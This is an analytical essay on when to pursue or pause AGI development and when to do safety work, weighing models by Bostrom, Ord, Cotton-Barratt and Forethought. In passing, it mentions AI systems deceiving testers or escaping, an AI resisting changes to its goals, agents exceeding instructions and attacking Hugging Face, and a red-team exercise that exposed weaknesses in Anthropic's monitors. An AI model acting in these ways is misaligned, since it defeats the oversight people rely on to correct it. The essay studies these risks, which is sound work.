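Waiting eight months reduces the risk only from 20% to about 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower it by about two percentage points, but people would also face a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes during that year. Excluding those who would have died in a failed launch anyway, this added risk is also about two points, so waiting longer gains nothing. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, because it takes that long for the risk to fall to the same 18.6%.

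Under the model, it is therefore best to accept almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the model. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. The result follows largely from counting only people who are already alive. The model gives no weight to the loss of all future generations, or to the loss of human control if people survive it. Bostrom left a fuller analysis for later, and in reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this point of view is correct.

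The earlier paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Bostrom cites as Binder's work from 2021, compares the risk of AGI with other threats to humanity as a whole. In its model, people should wait until another year of safety work adds less to the chance of success than those other threats take away. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who cared about their own survival would accept a higher risk. A few per cent is much less than 18.6%, so the choice of whose interests count can matter as much as any fact about AI.

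Bostrom's formula treats every year of research as equally useful, but he also considers the case where some years are more useful than others. Researchers have to guess what AGI will be like until it exists, when they can test it and use it to help with the work. After that point, Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He concludes that it may be best to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

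A late pause of this kind would be valuable, but developers have to be able to stop. A company with a two-month lead can't pause for a year without falling behind unless its rivals stop too. The system also has to be safe enough to study. If it can deceive its testers or escape, the period in which researchers learn most may also be the most dangerous. Bostrom gives a long list of problems with an early pause. It might push research into secret military projects, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that AI capabilities jump suddenly when the pause ends.

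### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has now tried a small delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He called the delay "substantial" in such a close race, according to WPXI.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas, improving existing models and using them to write code, so training in January can start from better methods than it would have in November.

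A waiting period would slow the feedback loop, because Anthropic would have to hold back each new model for a time before using it to improve the next. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it lasted throughout takeoff, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants required by law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, and they come from the forecasting model that METR's findings had already cast doubt on.

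The value of the six weeks doesn't depend only on whether they delay dangerous capabilities, though. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. This work could reduce the risk even if AGI arrived on the same day. It would be more reassuring if Anthropic could show that the work addressed the most dangerous problems. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that good choices can make the risks very small.

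Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even a delay that long would do little good without successful safety research. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting from 2026 to 2040 would reduce a 20% risk only to about 17% if researchers removed 1% of the remaining risk each year. If they could halve the risk in a year, waiting six months would reduce it to about 14%.

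## How the expected date should affect what is done now

Someone can accept every step of the takeover argument and still think it is too early to act. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might see its safety as a real problem but think the engineers of the 2050s will be much better able to solve it. Whether that is right depends on what people can usefully do today and what others will do later.

### Making jets safe in 1930

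Yann LeCun thinks most safety work has to wait for a design. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun compared the worry about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered before turbojets were invented, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called AI safety an engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. Unlike the complaint that AGI is too far off, this objection would hold even if AGI were five years away, as long as nobody knew how it would work.

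The comparison holds in that nobody can test an engine that doesn't exist. But jets became safe partly through crashes, and TIME's editors added a note saying that the process had killed thousands of passengers. Investigators could find the cause of each crash and engineers could change the next aircraft, but humans would no longer be able to do this after an AI takeover.

LeCun expects AI's failures to be small enough to learn from. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul that AI develops gradually in several fields, so an AI with superpowers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His claim about gradual development is wrong if takeoff is fast, and his claim about safety depends on somebody writing the standards before developers need them.

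LeCun also said in 2023 that if a system turns out not to be safe, "you just don't build it". For that to work, developers would have to recognise an unsafe system in time, and all of them would have to hold back. LeCun has himself done some early safety work, for a kind of machine that nobody has built. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make advanced AI safe, and he proposed building in fixed objectives that its outputs could not violate. This may or may not work.

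### Raising a baby AGI

Pei Wang made a more detailed case for waiting in Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety, wanted to speed up safety research and slow down research on AI's capabilities. Wang replied that an AGI would have to adapt to its experience, so its goals would change as it learned. Designers could no more guarantee that an AGI would be safe than parents could guarantee that their baby would never become a criminal. He thought safety would come mainly from education, and that nobody could work out how to educate a mind without knowing how it works. He expected people to learn most of this by interacting with "baby AGIs".

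Muehlhauser answered that some problems don't depend on the design. Whoever builds an AGI to do what people want has to find out what people want, which is difficult because their preferences are often inconsistent. He also argued that very different designs would have some behaviour in common. For example, an AI with a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later. Wang thought Muehlhauser's category of "AGI" covered too many different systems to support useful conclusions. Muehlhauser's claims about one theoretical design, for instance, hardly applied to Wang's own system, NARS.

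Events have partly supported both of them. Pre-training on human text, which neither man discussed, taught language models a great deal about what people want. Someone who spent the 2010s on a formal theory of human preferences might therefore have solved a problem that pre-training later made much easier. But a model that knows what people want doesn't necessarily act on it, and Muehlhauser's concern about AI protecting its goals still applies.

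A reader commenting on the exchange points out a gap in Wang's case. If nobody can make AGI safe in advance, that is a reason not to fund safety research, but not a reason to keep building AGI. Wang thought nobody had good enough evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

Waiting until the design is known could also be too late, because safety may determine which design to choose. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded, Muehlhauser gave the example of autopilot software. Its makers need guarantees about what it will do, so they build it very differently from a program that only has to solve a problem with as little effort as possible. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. If so, engineers who left safety until the end might have to start again.

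### Studying the systems that exist

A decade ago, some safety researchers largely accepted LeCun's premise. A project summary reproduced in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) said that superintelligent systems were probably many years away and would probably use different architectures from those of the time. It gave this as a possible reason to build up the field's long-term abilities.

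Researchers can now experiment on AI agents that deceive people and exceed their instructions. When METR's researcher played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, the exercise revealed weaknesses in monitors the company was using. People are learning about today's models in much the way Wang recommended, though these models may not be what he meant by baby AGIs. His 2012 argument is now a reason to do safety research on them.

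LeCun replies that language models will not become AGI. He and Dario Amodei therefore disagree about the technology as well as the risk, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) points out. If LeCun is right, some current safety work will be wasted. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would be useless on a system that planned without words. Better computer security would keep more of its value. So would an international agreement such as the ban on superintelligence that Miotti calls for in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), since its purpose doesn't depend on how anyone builds the system.

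Language models also need safety work, whether or not they lead to AGI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain agents. If he is right, better safety work would have prevented these incidents.

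The objection that safety research is premature is still reasonable if it means that nobody can yet write a detailed safety plan for a superintelligence of unknown design, but it no longer works as a general argument against doing safety research now.

### When a year of work is worth most

Even useful work may be worth more at another time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the main disadvantage of working early "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who works on it decades in advance may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved later anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

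Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early:

- **Course setting** means finding out which direction to take. A change of direction helps more if less effort has already gone the wrong way.
- **Self-improvement** includes training and better organisation, which pay off for longer if people do them sooner.
- **Growth** includes investing money and recruiting people. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
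- **Serial depth** matters when one stage of research has to finish before the next can start, so that hiring more people at the end can't make up for lost time. Ord was least sure about this one.

Ord concluded that people should mostly concentrate on the first three for about a decade and do more of the specialised research afterwards. AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, shows how this can work. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field, which Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

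The advice depends heavily on the date. Ord was writing when surveys of experts gave medians of 2040 or 2050 for human-level AI. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 24 years but grows by only 6% in two. If AGI is two years away, there is little time for investments to grow or for recruitment to produce results, and researchers can already see much of what they will have to deal with. Most of the effort should then go into specialised work straight away.

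### Why unlikely early dates can deserve more work

In a note added to his essay, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with pointing out a consideration he had missed. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each extra person makes more difference. Future researchers can help only if AGI comes late, so any help with an early AGI must come from people working now.

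Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared AGI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with AGI arriving in the 50 years after that (*L*, for later). The value of a little extra work aimed at each, *v*, has the ratio

***v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)**

where:

- *p* is the probability of the scenario.
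- *n* is how relevant today's work would be in it, which allows for nearsightedness.
- *r* is the total amount of work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution.

The last fraction has *L* on top because Cotton-Barratt assumes diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether making AGI safe will take a hundred researcher-years or a million, so he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The second increase takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year in it is worth a tenth as much.

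Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the institute. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So extra work on early AGI was about three times as valuable, even though early AGI was less than a quarter as likely. But the estimates varied a lot. Combining the lowest figure for each ratio gives about 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

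This model assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that the total grows exponentially, and that raising it by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on *h*, the amount of work people have already done on each problem, because an hour is a bigger percentage of a small total. The ratio becomes *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S). With a median of 3 for the second fraction, it is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours later AGI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably between the two models, and concluded only weakly that early AGI deserved more attention.

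The advantage of early AGI in the first model comes entirely from diminishing returns. If an hour of work were equally useful no matter how many people had already worked on the problem, the last fraction would disappear and the ratio would be 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33. The formula could also overstate the case for very early dates. If a solution needs ten years of sequential research, an extra researcher can't save a world in which AGI arrives in two years, even if hardly anyone else is working on the problem.

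Cotton-Barratt's 20-year period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AGI is at least as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years. If the probability ratio rose to 1 and nothing else changed, the two models would favour preparing for early AGI by factors of 15 and 3. But AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2035 would both count as "soon", and people now have to choose which of the two to prepare for.

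### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares timelines by their leverage, which it defines as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. To decide what to do, people also need to estimate how likely that timeline is.

As an illustration, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. A year of somebody's work does one unit of good if it prepares for an early AGI and AGI does come early. A year spent preparing for a late AGI does half a unit if AGI comes late. The expected values are

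0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for early work, and 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 for late work.

Preparing for late AGI is slightly better despite its lower leverage. If that leverage were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the value of preparing for late AGI would be 0.28, and preparing for early AGI would be better. The calculation also assumes that work for one date is useless if AGI arrives at the other. If work for early AGI still did a tenth of a unit of good when AGI came late, its value would rise to 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.1) = 0.37, and it would be the better choice.

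People often argue that work has more leverage if timelines are short, because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of takeover is higher. Forethought adds that people worried about AI safety now have close links with the leading companies, and may lose them if governments or Chinese companies take the lead. But longer timelines allow more time to gather money and researchers and to understand the problem. It is also hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, while a funder with more time could start new organisations, train people and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers during a slower takeoff.

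Forethought also argues that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if no takeover happens, for three possible dates for the full automation of AI research. They multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous conditions hold:

| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
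|---|---|---|---|
| Mia: fewer than 20 people don't end up with nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Mia: no other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Mia: enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Mia: they reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **Mia's overall figure** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** |
| **Will's overall figure** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

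(Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) Mia and Will think a few people are more likely to seize power in a fast takeoff in 2027, and that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are more likely to be in control by 2045. The future without takeover is therefore worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario by Mia's figures, and about 1.5 times as much by Will's. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

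Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can do that, and suggests they concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests 2045 for people who want to improve the future in other ways, because their work is wasted if AI takes over, which Forethought thinks is less likely by then.

The numbers are very uncertain. Mia calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and both say they could easily have favoured short timelines on another day. They had expected longer timelines to look better until they thought about China's growing influence. The estimates also depend on opinions about which governments and values are good. A reader who only wants to prevent a takeover can leave them out, which strengthens the case for working on early dates.

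The advice is also almost a year old. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, a researcher who started in January 2026 had nearly two years to prepare, while someone starting now has about 13 months. Unless their work is useful almost immediately, they will have less influence than if they had started then.

### Planning for more than one date

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should not choose between short and long timelines, because the evidence supports a very wide range. In March 2026 his median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the pace of science and technology. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. At the time, Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A government that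 planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since moved many forecasts earlier, but they still cover several years.

Ord warns officials not to treat this uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date they prefer. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to go away won't work either, because Ord expects it to last until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be left.

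Long projects lose some of their value because AGI might come first, but often less than people think. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so a book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. For a forecaster who now puts that chance at 60%, a book keeps only 40%, but it could still be worth writing if, without AGI arriving first, it would do three times as much good as the alternative.

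Preparing for later dates also means relying less on current conditions. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more president, other companies may lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. Personal contacts at a leading AI company would be useful in 2027, but the company might not exist in 2035.

Diminishing returns are a reason to divide the work between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI. In the illustration above, preparing for late AGI was worth 0.35 and preparing for early AGI 0.30. If those figures apply when both get equal amounts of work, and doubling the work on either one halves the value of adding more to it, the best division is 30 to 35, or about 46% of the work for early AGI and 54% for late. This division is for the community as a whole, so individuals can specialize. One researcher can spend all year testing monitors for current models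 while another trains students who will graduate in 2031.

Mowshowitz says a plan isn't good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Planning for that date therefore largely means planning how to get more time.

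Ord thinks governments and the public do too little to prepare for AGI arriving early, while specialists may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer.

### The costs of being wrong

People who warn that AGI is near are likely to look foolish even if their probabilities are right. If the chance of disaster is 20% each year, the chance of three years passing without one is 0.8³, or about 51%, so a forecaster who gave the right probability would still, more often than not, have to explain why nothing had happened. Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking silly probably led people to do too little work on scenarios in which AGI arrives early. He also warned that if this work became too prominent and came across as a confident prediction of an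 early date, it could make it harder to get attention later.

This danger is now real. In a 2023 survey of 119 chief executives that Taylor reports, 8% said AI could destroy humanity within five years and another 34% said within ten. If 2028 passes safely, many people will conclude that the 8% were wrong, even though they said only that it could happen. Ord expects something similar to happen to *AI 2027*, which much of the press reported as a firm prediction. Giving a range of dates with probabilities reduces the damage but makes the warning less memorable.

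False alarms also use up money and attention that could have gone to people whom AI is harming now. A regulator has limited staff, and those who draft rules for superintelligence aren't investigating fraud or discrimination. The conflict is smaller for work that helps with both present harms and takeover, such as protecting computers from ordinary criminals and rogue agents. It is greatest for research that would be useful only if a takeover were coming.

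LeCun also told Forlini that it is "incredibly destructive" for Amodei and Sam Altman to say AI could kill everyone. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Their distress is a good reason to phrase warnings carefully, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

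Preparing too late could do far more harm than any of this, because people can recover from a wasted research grant but not from a permanent loss of control. That justifies spending a good deal to prepare for an early date, even an unlikely one, but not every precaution. Stopping AI research for ten years could lead to deaths by delaying cures, so it needs much stronger evidence than a research grant does. Working out how governments could check that every company had paused would do far less harm than pausing. It would waste some negotiators' time if the alarm proved false, but would let governments act on a real one without first spending years on an agreement.
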